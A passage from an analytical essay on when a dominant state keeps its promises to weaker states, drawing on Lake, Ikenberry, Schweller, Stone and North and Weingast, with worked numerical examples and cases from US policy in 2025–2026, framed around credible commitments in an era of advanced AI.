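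Subordinate states are in a better legal position than employees, because their sovereignty belongs to them and the hegemon did not grant it. But if a hegemon could override any of their decisions with little loss to itself, they would control their remaining affairs, and keep any say it gave them in its own decisions, only for as long as it found their goodwill useful. They can in turn withdraw their recognition of its authority, and the more the hegemon would lose if they did, the better protected they are.

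The end of fixed exchange rates shows a hegemon accepting a loss of authority. After 1945 most Western European countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which gave Washington great influence over their monetary policies and responsibility for the whole system. By 1975 the United States had broken the system, largely for domestic reasons. According to Lake, European states regained some control of their monetary policy, and American economic hierarchy over Western Europe vanished. American authority over European security lasted much longer. The Europeans' ability to withdraw the monetary authority they had granted did not save the arrangement, because Washington wanted freedom in domestic policy more than it wanted that authority.

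Several writers see a broader breakdown under the second Trump administration. The political scientist Stephen Walt, interviewed by Hedges in *The Predatory Hegemon*, uses "predatory hegemony" for policies that extract deference and short-term gains from weaker states, including allies. He says many countries are giving way for now while looking for ways to reduce their dependence, and he expects a lasting decline in American wealth, influence and security. Watkins (2026), in *Trump Abroad*, lists recent uses of force, including the bombardment of Caracas, the seizure of Venezuela's president and blockades of Iran and Cuba. Musgrave, in *Dual Collapse*, compares this reliance on force to Woodrow Wilson's occupations in the Caribbean and describes a withdrawal from hegemony that both the left and the right had long asked for.

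This is commentary, and nobody has yet measured the change the way Lake measured the years to 2000. Walt's prediction agrees with Lake's theory, in which a dominant state loses its authority through abuse, but he describes a delay that weakens the penalty. If dependent countries need five years to find alternatives, the effect is the same as if they took five years to notice a breach. The first hegemon in the earlier table would then honour a share of about 35 instead of 54. A government that looks only a few years ahead might honour nothing.

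### Ruling through a friendly faction

Lake's early work treats a subordinate country largely as a single party to the bargain. In *Indirect Rule* (2024), he considers the groups within it. The dominant state supports a local group whose aims are close to its own, and the group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers. As examples of leaders of such groups, Lake's slides *How to Run an Empire* (2020) contrast Adolfo Díaz, president of Nicaragua from 1911 to 1917 and again from 1926 to 1929, with Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of West Germany from 1949 to 1963. When the allied group is small, it must rule autocratically and the hierarchy is illegitimate, whereas a large group can win elections, and the hierarchy looks voluntary.

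The slides set out a model in which policy runs from 0, which the opposition prefers, to 1, which the dominant state prefers. The allied group prefers a policy in between. Without outside help, policy settles at λπ, where π is the group's effort and λ its leader's competence. If the dominant state spends γ on supporting the group, policy moves to λ(π + γ). Some of γ helps the group suppress its opponents, and some pays it for further concessions. The dominant state values policy x at σx, where σ reflects the assets it has at risk in the country. It can also fight, for a payoff of roughly pσ − c, where p is its chance of victory and c the cost of war.

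Let σ be 10, λ be 0.5 and π be 0.4. Left alone, the country adopts a policy of 0.2, which is worth 2 to the dominant state. If the dominant state spends 0.6 on support, policy moves to 0.5, which is worth 5, or 4.4 after subtracting the support. A war with a 60% chance of victory and a cost of 3 would be worth only 3, so indirect rule is best for the dominant state. If the chance of victory rises to 95% and the cost falls to 0.5, war is worth 9. The allied group then has to offer a policy of at least 0.9 to avoid war, however far that is from the policy it prefers.

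Lake applies the model to three regions, with the ratings for the Middle East marked as tentative.

| | Caribbean Basin, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of American victory | High | Moderate | High |
| Cost of war to the United States | Low | High | Moderate |
| Cost of supporting the allied group | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing a leader | Low | High | Moderate |
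| Prediction | Indirect rule, leaders often replaced; force possible | Indirect rule; left to domestic politics in some cases | Indirect rule; force or domestic politics possible |

The United States relied on both Díaz and Adenauer as local allies, but it could replace a Caribbean leader far more easily than a German one. It treated them differently at least partly because Adenauer could do more to harm its interests.

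Indirect rule still has drawbacks for the dominant state. Benjamin Fordham, reviewing *Indirect Rule*, notes that the dominant state may have to spend heavily to keep its allies in power, that they may drag it into conflicts, and that the groups they defeat tend to become hostile to it. He finds the account persuasive but doubts that indirect rule is the only process at work, since the book's cases differ widely in how people resisted American power.

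### When compliance is not worth buying

Lake's bargain assumes that the dominant state can get something it wants at lower cost by consent than by force. The condition for a self-enforcing promise makes this assumption precise. Let V be the yearly value to the hegemon of a country's compliance, F the yearly cost of getting it by force, and G the yearly cost of getting it by keeping a friendly faction in power. If the bargain with the whole country breaks down, the hegemon will use force or the faction, whichever costs less, or do without compliance if both cost more than V. The cooperation surplus is then the smallest of V, F and G, and the largest share the hegemon will honour is d times that amount. The following cases are invented and use d = 0.9.

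| Value of compliance (V) | Cost of force (F) | Cost of a faction (G) | Largest share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 15 | 4.5 |

In the second case, the rest of the country gets less because the hegemon can buy off a part of it. The third is close to domination. The hegemon values compliance as much as before, but it has little reason to offer much in return because it can easily force the country to comply. In the fourth, the hegemon would leave the country alone if the bargain failed, rather than use force or a faction, and the country would lose whatever order or benefits it had been receiving. The states that gave up competing under the 2024 offer on AI would move towards this last case.

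If compliance loses its value, therefore, neither consent nor indirect rule survives. The hegemon then neglects the weaker state, or may use force if it still wants something it can take without anyone's help, such as land or minerals.

A fall in G can also be temporary, because a ruler may learn to do without the faction. Henn, Marchais and Mugaruka (2024) studied armed groups in eastern Congo that let village chiefs collect taxes and settle disputes for them. The more power a chief had over the villagers relative to the group, the more the group left to him. The chiefs' efforts made the groups more legitimate, and over time the groups collected more taxes themselves and took over administering justice. Armed groups and village chiefs are very different from hegemons and weaker states, but a weaker state could lose its bargaining position in the same way, once the hegemon has learned to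 do its work.

Lake (2014) argues in *Dominance and subordination in world politics* that norms and ideals follow from transfers of authority and make those transfers easier, but are not the main source of international order. A subordinate with nothing left to trade could still appeal to a norm of restraint, but on his account the trade itself had largely produced that norm.

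## Binding through international institutions

Lake lists giving others a say in decisions as one of several ways for a dominant state to show restraint. John Ikenberry makes it the centre of his theory. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what the winners of great wars do with their sudden power and found that since 1815 they have increasingly built joint institutions that limit every member, including themselves. Through this *institutional self-binding*, a dominant state deliberately accepts rules and joint bodies that limit its later use of power.

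### The victor's bargain

A great war destroys the old rules and leaves one state with what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to use its position to build an order that they support willingly. To build that order, it has to calm their fears of both domination and abandonment.

The winner's lead is greatest when the war ends, and its leaders expect the others to recover. Ikenberry, quoted by the political scientist Henry Nau, describes the leading state as "sitting on a declining power base". If it uses its lead to win every dispute, it gains a great deal for some years but little afterwards. Rules it writes while it has the most influence over them may go on benefiting it after the lead has gone. The winner therefore offers to limit its use of power, and in return the others accept institutions that suit it. They agree because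 the same institutions make the winner less likely to dominate or abandon them.

Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that wins an election cannot abolish the next one, so the losers can accept a defeat they know is limited and temporary. The historian Roland, reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's formula for a stable order, "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

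The book compares three settlements. In 1815 Britain wanted a general guarantee of security, but the plan failed mainly because the other powers were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia, for instance, conducted a personal and eccentric foreign policy. In 1919 several of the winners were democracies and the Europeans wanted an American commitment, yet the settlement collapsed. In 1945 the American lead was much larger, most of the states involved were democracies, and the institutions lasted.

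Ikenberry concludes that self-binding goes further when the winner's lead is larger and when the parties are democratic. Three cases are few for testing two causes, especially since both causes were strongest in the same case, 1945. He attributes the failure of 1919 largely to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and to missed opportunities. That may be correct, but it leaves only two cases that the theory explains on its own.

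### How the institutions of 1945 were meant to bind

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a series of alliances in Asia. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", but argues that the institutions still limited it.

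International institutions bound the United States partly through joint decisions. NATO acts by consensus, so Washington has to persuade its allies before it can act in the alliance's name. The allies also gained a voice inside American politics, which is unusually open to outsiders. A foreign government can lobby Congress as well as the president, and it can usually see a change of policy coming.

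Other limits grow with time. Officers train for joint commands and companies build factories for open markets, and both groups then defend the institutions at home. Each year of adaptation makes the alternatives harder to adopt. France shows how this can work. In 1966, President de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's joint command and told the alliance to move its headquarters out of the country, but he kept France a member, and it rejoined the command in 2009.

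International institutions gave other members a say in American decisions, but the written terms bind the United States only lightly. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, each member answers an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", and since 1969 any member has been able to leave on a year's notice. The United States can veto resolutions of the UN Security Council. It also holds about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%.

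Self-binding therefore depends mainly on the investments that build up around an institution. McLaren's trade model and Lake's findings on defence spending suggest that these investments may tie the weaker members more tightly than the strongest one.

It is hard to tell from the Cold War how much the institutions mattered, because fear of the Soviet Union also held the allies together. Ikenberry (1998) admits this in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* and puts more weight on what happened afterwards. He argues that realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, wrongly expected the alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone. He also thinks the institutions reassured Moscow enough for it to accept a united Germany inside NATO.

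Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, adds that institutional limits give other states less reason to form a coalition against the leader. In a more coercive order, they might want such a coalition but be too weak to form one. The political scientist William Wohlforth attributed the calm of the 1990s to that weakness, arguing that no possible coalition could match the United States. A lack of resistance to a hegemon therefore doesn't show whether other states feel safe or helpless.

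### A fading lead and a permanent one

Ikenberry claims that a wider gap in power makes the bargain easier to strike, because the winner can more easily give up short-term gains and the weaker states have more to fear without a deal. The condition for a self-enforcing promise, c ≤ d(v − w), seems to imply the opposite, because the more a hegemon can secure alone (w), the smaller the promised share (c) it will honour.

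A bargain can be easier to strike because its terms are worse for the weaker side, which resolves part of the disagreement. Frightened states accept less. In Forethought's example, the minimum the trailing power will accept falls from 100 units to about 1 as its chances worsen.

Ikenberry's argument also includes something that the condition leaves out, which is the hegemon's own future weakness. Take the hegemon in the earlier table that gets 100 a year with the others' cooperation and 95 without it, and so honours a share of at most 4.5. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that its lead will end before the next. It will then get 80 a year for good if the institutions still stand, but only 40 if it has broken its word and the others have abandoned them. With d = 0.9, that difference is worth 400 when the lead ends. If c is now the yearly cost of restraint while the lead lasts, the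 hegemon will accept it if

c ≤ d[(1 − h)(v − w) + 400h].

| Chance each year that the lead ends | Average length of the lead | Largest yearly cost of restraint accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | For ever | 4.5 |
| 1% | 100 years | 8.1 |
| 5% | 20 years | 22.3 |
| 10% | 10 years | 40 |

The hegemon has the same lead today in every row of the table, but it accepts about five times as much restraint when it expects that lead to last twenty years as when it expects it to last forever. A hegemon with a wide lead can therefore make credible promises if it expects the gap to close. In 1945, much of the American lead came from the destruction of other industrial countries, which were sure to rebuild.

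The weaker states bear the cost of this restraint after the hegemon declines. If the hegemon's extra 40 a year comes entirely from them, and they are as patient as it is, they will want restraint worth at least 18 a year when the yearly chance of decline is 5%. That is close to the ceiling of 22.3. Ikenberry notes that weaker states might prefer to wait for the hegemon to decline and get a better deal then. States with ruined cities can't easily wait. If they value a gain next year at only 0.8 of the same gain this year, they will accept restraint worth 8 a year, so a disparity in power makes agreement easier when it comes with urgent need.

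Once the hegemon has lost its lead, however, the other states have to keep following rules that favour it, though it can no longer impose them. If the hegemon thinks there is only an even chance that they will, the 400 in the formula becomes 200, and at 5% the ceiling falls from 22.3 to 13.3. Ikenberry's case therefore depends on institutions being hard for any state to undo.

A hegemon that expects to lead forever has no future weakness to insure against, so it loses Ikenberry's motive for restraint and has only the present surplus as a reason to bind itself. A decisive strategic advantage is permanent by definition. If a government believed that AI was about to give it one, it would lose this motive at once, even if the belief later turned out to be false.

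### Schweller's objection

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted that binding institutions limit a hegemon. He argued that if a strong state controls an institution, it can use the institution to bind weaker states but is not itself bound, which is similar to Hobbes's point about a sovereign bound only by himself. If the strong state doesn't control the institution, the institution can't make it obey. In his view, the other democracies stayed with the United States after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions, and the institutions lasted for the same reason.

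Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the debate in letters in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Schweller noted that since the Cold War the United States, though supposedly bound by institutions, had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan. He thought that it might fight in Iraq again. The United States invaded Iraq the following year without the Security Council's approval.

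Ikenberry anticipates part of the objection in his book. He claims only that institutions restrain the leader to some extent, and he thinks that looking for individual acts of cheating misses how they work. He argues that relations among the industrial democracies have become so dense that serious cheating either cannot happen or would not matter much. This is a strong claim that evidence could disprove.

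Robert Jervis offered a more cautious defence. He conceded that an institution will not stop a major power when it makes a decision, and that American power and insularity make Schweller "more convincing than Ikenberry". But he argued that institutions may by then have shaped what the power wants and what it can do. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status, so later German governments had none to consider using. Even Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologue, argued against invading Poland in 1981 because Moscow had publicly committed itself to a peace policy.

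On this account, institutions work less by making it disadvantageous to break a promise than by making states unwilling or unable to break one. The effect is slow, and Jervis found it weakest in the United States, the country it would most need to restrain. Schweller proposed a test. If Jervis was right, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines. If they depart more often, the institutions probably never had much effect of their own.

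### Institutions that let the strongest state override them

In *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), Randall Stone accepts that formal rules cannot bind the strongest state and asks why it joins institutions. He distinguishes three kinds of power. *Structural power* comes from having good alternatives to the institution, *formal power* comes from votes and other legal rights, and *informal power* is the ability to get one's way outside the normal procedures. A state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that would badly hurt it. Weaker states can make that promise because leaving would hurt them more.

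In ordinary times, weaker states can have more formal control than their size would justify. In exchange, the strongest state can take over temporarily when its interests are strongly affected. The rules must discourage such takeovers enough to keep them rare, usually through bad publicity, but not so much that the strongest state leaves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hegemon gains 10 a year from an institution, except in one year in ten, when obeying the rules would make it lose 150. If it always had to obey the rules, it would lose 6 a year on average, so it would stay out. If it can override the rules in those years and lose only 20 from bad publicity, it gains 7 a year on average. The weaker states gain 10 in an ordinary year and lose 30 when the hegemon overrides the rules. With one override every ten years, they gain 6 a year on average, and they would do better to leave only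 if overrides came more often than one year in four.

That limit is higher when the weaker states have worse alternatives outside the institution. If they lost 10 a year outside it, they would put up with overrides in up to half of all years.

In his 2011 book *Controlling Institutions*, Stone uses the IMF as his main case. Its executive board is weak and its management has wide discretion, which lets the United States informally secure exceptions for countries it considers important. Stone argues that the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world by leaning too far towards American preferences. The Security Council had the opposite problem, and the United States sidelined it when it would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

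Ikenberry expects a larger lead to make it easier for a state to bind itself, whereas Stone expects a dominant state to exert more informal control when power is more unequal. Stone also argues that as American structural power declines, the United States has to act with more restraint to keep institutions legitimate. The two accounts are compatible if Ikenberry's describes how an institution is founded and Stone's describes how it operates day to day. But Stone's argument implies that a state whose lead is growing will override the rules more often, and a partner that joined when overrides were rarer may not be able to leave.

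### Trade rules as an American commitment

Research on trade gives the clearest account of how self-binding works. In *US national power and the post-war trading regime*, Goldstein and Gowa (2002) argue that when power is very unequal and markets are imperfect, world markets stay open only if the strongest state can credibly commit to free trade. They examine the voting rules, dispute procedures and provisions for regional trade blocs in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), its successor the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a third organisation that governments planned but never created. They conclude that these rules let members punish the United States for cheating, and so made free trade its best policy.

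How much a country can punish a dominant power under trade rules depends on the size of its own market. In 1952 GATT's members authorised the Netherlands to restrict imports of American wheat flour in response to American limits on dairy products, but the Dutch never did. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted his tariffs on steel after a WTO ruling and a threat by the European Union (EU) to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. In 2007 Antigua won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling, and it was still asking for a settlement a decade later. The EU and Antigua had the same legal rights under WTO procedures, but the EU could also threaten to restrict access to a large market.

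Under WTO rules, only the injured party may retaliate, and only in proportion to its loss. These rules make retaliation lawful and predictable, but they exclude the joint embargo, which the German towns used to make Bruges give way and which would let small members deter a large one.

The United States also weakened the system without leaving it. The WTO's members appoint the judges of its appeals body by consensus, and from 2017 Washington blocked every appointment. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a government that loses a ruling can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Some members, including the EU and Canada, have set up a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

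### The United States in 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change. A memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 international bodies that the United States would leave or stop funding, 31 of them part of the United Nations. In other cases the United States put pressure on partners without leaving the treaty it shared with them.

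| Commitment | Terms of exit | American action |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | One year's notice and payment of that fiscal year's dues, under a 1948 resolution of Congress | Gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later |
| Paris Agreement | One year's notice | Gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later |
| Trade agreement with Canada and Mexico (USMCA) | Six months' notice | Gave no notice; imposed tariffs on both partners in March 2025 |
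| NATO | One year's notice | Gave no notice; threatened eight members with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026 |

The United States faced few legal consequences for leaving the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO's constitution contains no exit clause, but the United States had reserved the right to leave when it joined in 1948. The WHO reported that the American dues for 2024 and 2025 were still unpaid when the country left, but it had no means of collecting them. Much of the immediate loss fell on the WHO, whose members cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and raised their own dues. They also adopted an agreement on pandemics in May 2025 without the United States. The other members' continued cooperation supports Ikenberry's view that institutions last, but they could not keep their strongest member from leaving.

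The tariffs on Canada and Mexico broke with the USMCA, the trade agreement Trump had signed in 2018. His orders declared emergencies over drugs and migration and set a 25% duty on most goods. The USMCA allows each party to take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, so a government that invokes the clause claims the right to decide for itself whether its measures are justified. The duties took effect on 4 March 2025. Two days later, Trump exempted goods that met the agreement's rules of origin, after pressure from American carmakers whose supply chains cross the borders several times. This is the mechanism Ikenberry describes, in which companies that have invested in an arrangement defend it at home.

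Canada retaliated against C$30 billion of American goods, but in September 2025 it lifted most of its counter-tariffs while many American duties stayed in place. In August 2025 the EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods while accepting an American duty of 15% on most of its own exports. Models of tariff wars between unequal countries predict lopsided results like these. The US Supreme Court imposed a domestic limit in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law behind many of the American tariffs did not authorise them.

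The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, tested an alliance among democracies. A 1951 defence agreement already gave the United States bases there while recognising Danish sovereignty. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a tariff of 10% on Denmark and seven other European allies from February, rising to 25% in June, until Denmark agreed to sell the island. He dropped the threat four days later, citing the outline of a deal reached with NATO's secretary general.

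In those four days American share prices fell sharply, EU governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament suspended work on approving the 2025 trade deal. Nobody outside the White House can say which of these mattered most, but the pressure came from states and investors that still had something to withhold. NATO gave Trump someone to negotiate with and a way to retreat, but it could not have ruled against him because it decides by consensus.

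The two years are evidence against Ikenberry's claim that serious cheating among the industrial democracies could not happen or would not matter. By Schweller's test, they are also evidence against Jervis, at least for the United States, which departed from the rules more often after eighty years of membership than it had before. The other members mostly kept to the rules, as Jervis would expect of countries that institutions influence more.

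Ikenberry's theory explains the American motive less well. It implies that a leader that expects to decline will keep institutions that favour it. The administration may have concluded that existing institutions no longer favoured the United States, since it complained in the order withdrawing from the WHO that the country paid far more than China. It may also have expected American dominance to last, which would have given it less reason to accept restraint. The official texts support the first explanation more directly, but the two are compatible.

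Ikenberry anticipated some of this. He wrote in 2017 that a hostile revisionist power had arrived and was sitting in the Oval Office. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he reconsidered the book's arguments in light of the Iraq war, the rise of China and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By then he had conceded that his early account of the order's stability after 1989 was too strong. In *Why American Power Endures* (2022), he still rejected the view that the American-led order was in decline.

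European leaders have become less confident. President Biden's officials had presented the United States as the great defender of the rules-based order. *The Rules-Based International Order* contrasts this with the German reaction in early 2025, when Friedrich Merz, soon to be chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture".

Glaser (2019) also criticises the concept of a liberal order, which he finds inward-looking because it explains how members treat one another but explains little about how they treat outside states. Even where Ikenberry's mechanisms work, they protect governments that have a seat, a vote and friends in Washington. A rival that gave up its own AI programme in return for a share of the benefits, as Amodei proposed in 2024, might receive the share without any of these.

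## Courts, voters and officials inside the dominant state

Foreign governments with little influence in Washington may still get some protection from American judges, legislators, officials and voters who hold their president to the law. These people can impose a loss on a leader even when foreigners cannot. One hegemon in the earlier table gets 100 a year with or without the others' cooperation, so it would honour no promise to them. If its leaders would lose the equivalent of 10 a year at home for breaking a promise, w would fall to 90, and with d = 0.9 they would honour a share of up to 9. Ikenberry gives open domestic politics as one reason democracies bind themselves better than other states. But it is difficult to find anyone at home who would impose such a loss on a leader for the sake of foreigners.

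### How Parliament made royal debts believable

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) compares how the Crown borrowed before and after the revolution.

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, mostly borrowed by force. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back. He also sold the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He then sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. The courts offered little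 help, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

These kings had a reason to keep their promises because they wanted to borrow again, but North and Weingast explain that a king at war cared much less about the future because he might not survive to need another loan. In the condition for a self-enforcing promise, d therefore falls just when the king most needs money, which shrinks the largest promise he will keep. Institutions matter most in those years, when reputation is too weak to restrain him.

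After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large new loan to form the Bank of England, which then managed the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the king would have struggled to use the rest of the loan. Investors promised a third of the loan by the end of the first day, and all of it within about two weeks.

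| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 |

The debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years, most of them at war with France. Long-term loans carried 14% interest in 1693, 6 to 8% later in the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have supplied so much more money at falling rates unless they thought the government was much more likely to repay.

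Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, dispute this argument's claim about interest rates. They find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. The rates also moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run. Borrowing still grew, perhaps because lenders trusted the new system enough to lend far more, but charged for the risk until they had seen it survive several wars. A hegemon that reformed its constitution to reassure other states might likewise wait decades for them to trust the reform fully.

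Historians also disagree about why the settlement held. North and Weingast stress that Parliament had removed two kings and could credibly threaten to remove another. Greif and Rubin object that Parliament had no army in 1688 and could not credibly threaten to raise one, and give more weight to its legitimacy. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, thinks the main achievement was a solid coalition within the elite, more than secure property rights. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) credits the rise of landowners who had grown rich from commercial farming and did not depend on royal favour. On any of these accounts, the king had to deal with people whose wealth or standing did not come from him.

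### Citizens, captains and crowds

A constitution restrains a ruler only if people act when he breaks it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler takes 4 from one group of citizens and will back down only if a second group resists as well. Resisting costs each group 1. The second group has lost nothing, so it will join in only if it expects to need the first group's help later. If it helps now and the ruler tries to take 4 from it next year, the first group will help in return, and the second group will save 4 at a cost of 1 for its own resistance. If the second group values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, helping is worthwhile when it thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 37%. If the ruler also offers it 1 of what he takes from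 the first group in exchange for staying out, the chance has to be above about 74%. A constitution helps by setting out in advance which acts everyone should treat as an attack on all of them.

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) explains why a ruler might want to be easier to punish. In his model, a leader who conquers an island must defeat challengers who arrive at random times. He needs captains, who will fight for him only if they expect him to reward them afterwards. Between battles he can govern without them, so he is tempted not to pay them.

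In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. If every rival has 30 captains, a leader who recruits 30 of his own has even odds in each battle and has to promise each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in total. That leaves him 15 a year, and at a 5% discount rate his position is worth 100 to him. If he cheats his captains and they can only refuse to fight next time, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and because the captains know this, they never join him. But if they can depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating, so he will pay them and they are willing to fight for him.

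Myerson concludes that a leader gains from a court, a regular gathering where his supporters learn of one another's grievances and can bring him down together. A leader without a court could not recruit anybody against rivals who had one.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), consider people outside the court. The poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as after a lost war or in a slump. Suppose a revolution would be worth 100 to them, and the rich can hand over at most 40 in a year when one threatens. If the threat has a one-in-ten chance of returning in each later year, the poor can expect future payments worth 36 today. With the first payment, they would get 76, so they revolt. A permanent transfer of 10 a year would be worth 100 and satisfy them, but the rich would stop paying once the threat had passed.

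The rich can make their promises to the poor more credible by giving them the vote, which the poor can still use after unrest ends. One of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples is the Reform Act of 1832, which enlarged the British electorate after serious riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent the need for a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that democracy may collapse, and the poor lose the vote, if the rich can still stage a coup and have enough to gain from it.

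### Foreigners without a vote

The enforcers in these theories all live in the ruler's own country and have some power over him. Weingast's model suggests why they might not use that power to protect foreigners. Citizens who see their government cheat another state will usually think it unlikely to cheat them next, and the foreign victims can seldom promise to help them in return. Patell and Guest also doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary.

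Myerson makes a similar point about the court. If the courtiers regard some people as alien, a leader can cheat those people without losing his supporters' trust, so nothing protects their claims on him. In an early example mentioned by North and Weingast, Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews, who had lent him money, once Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale in the late thirteenth century. Later, the Parliament that made royal debts safe for British investors did much less for the American colonists, who elected none of its members. In 1766 it claimed the right to make laws binding them "in all cases whatsoever".

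Modern American courts give foreign states little help with broken promises. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether a president may end a treaty alone. Taiwan's supporters in Congress achieved more through the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for arms sales to the island but does not commit the United States to defend it.

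International judgments have not been much more effective. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts did not have to enforce the ruling, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

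Foreigners are safer when their claims overlap with those of insiders. In the eighteenth century, Dutch investors held a good deal of British government debt. They had no votes in Britain, but they owned the same securities as British investors, so the government could hardly default on the Dutch alone. Myerson's court can also protect outsiders if its members see a breach against outsiders as a warning about how the leader will treat his own supporters. A dominant state could create such overlaps deliberately, for example by paying its own companies to make the medicines it had promised abroad. Those companies would have a reason to complain if the deliveries stopped.

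### The tariff ruling of February 2026

American importers gave Canada, Mexico and many other countries this kind of indirect protection. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drugs and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose tariffs. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods, rates of up to 145% on some Chinese goods, and at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. Learning Resources, a maker of educational toys, challenged the tariffs in one case. A group of small businesses led by V.O.S. Selections, a wine importer, brought another, and a dozen states also sued.

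On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, not the president. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, in the majority. Trump could not dismiss them, a protection that English judges gained after 1688.

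The government obeyed. It estimated that it would have to refund about $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers, according to the National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. By late October customs officials had validated claims worth nearly $138 billion. But the government is appealing against the order that extended refunds to importers who had not sued.

The administration also began to rebuild the tariffs under other laws. It first imposed a 10% tariff on imports from all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such measures for 150 days unless Congress extends them. A trade court ruled against this tariff in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the tariff expired in July. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the same act, which concerns unfair foreign trade practices and has no such time limit.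 Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that the administration used Section 301 to impose new tariffs on 60 economies, and that importers are challenging these tariffs too. The Associated Press's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild tariff wall* (2026) quoted a former trade official in July who expected the administration to "raise the tariff wall again".

The ruling shows that insiders can stop a powerful president, and few foreign governments could have made Washington give back $166 billion. But the Court was enforcing Congress's power over taxes and did not decide whether the duties on Canada and Mexico broke the USMCA. If Congress had voted for the same duties, they would have broken that agreement just as much, and the ruling would not have stopped them. The refunds go only to the importers who paid the duties, so a Canadian exporter who lost customers gets nothing.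 The duties on Canada and Mexico had also been in force for almost a year by the time of the ruling.

The case therefore offers limited reassurance to a government that has given up its AI programme for a share of the benefits. American importers sued because they were paying the tariffs themselves. If the United States stopped sending benefits abroad, few Americans would lose money, and some might gain.

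### When machines replace the insiders

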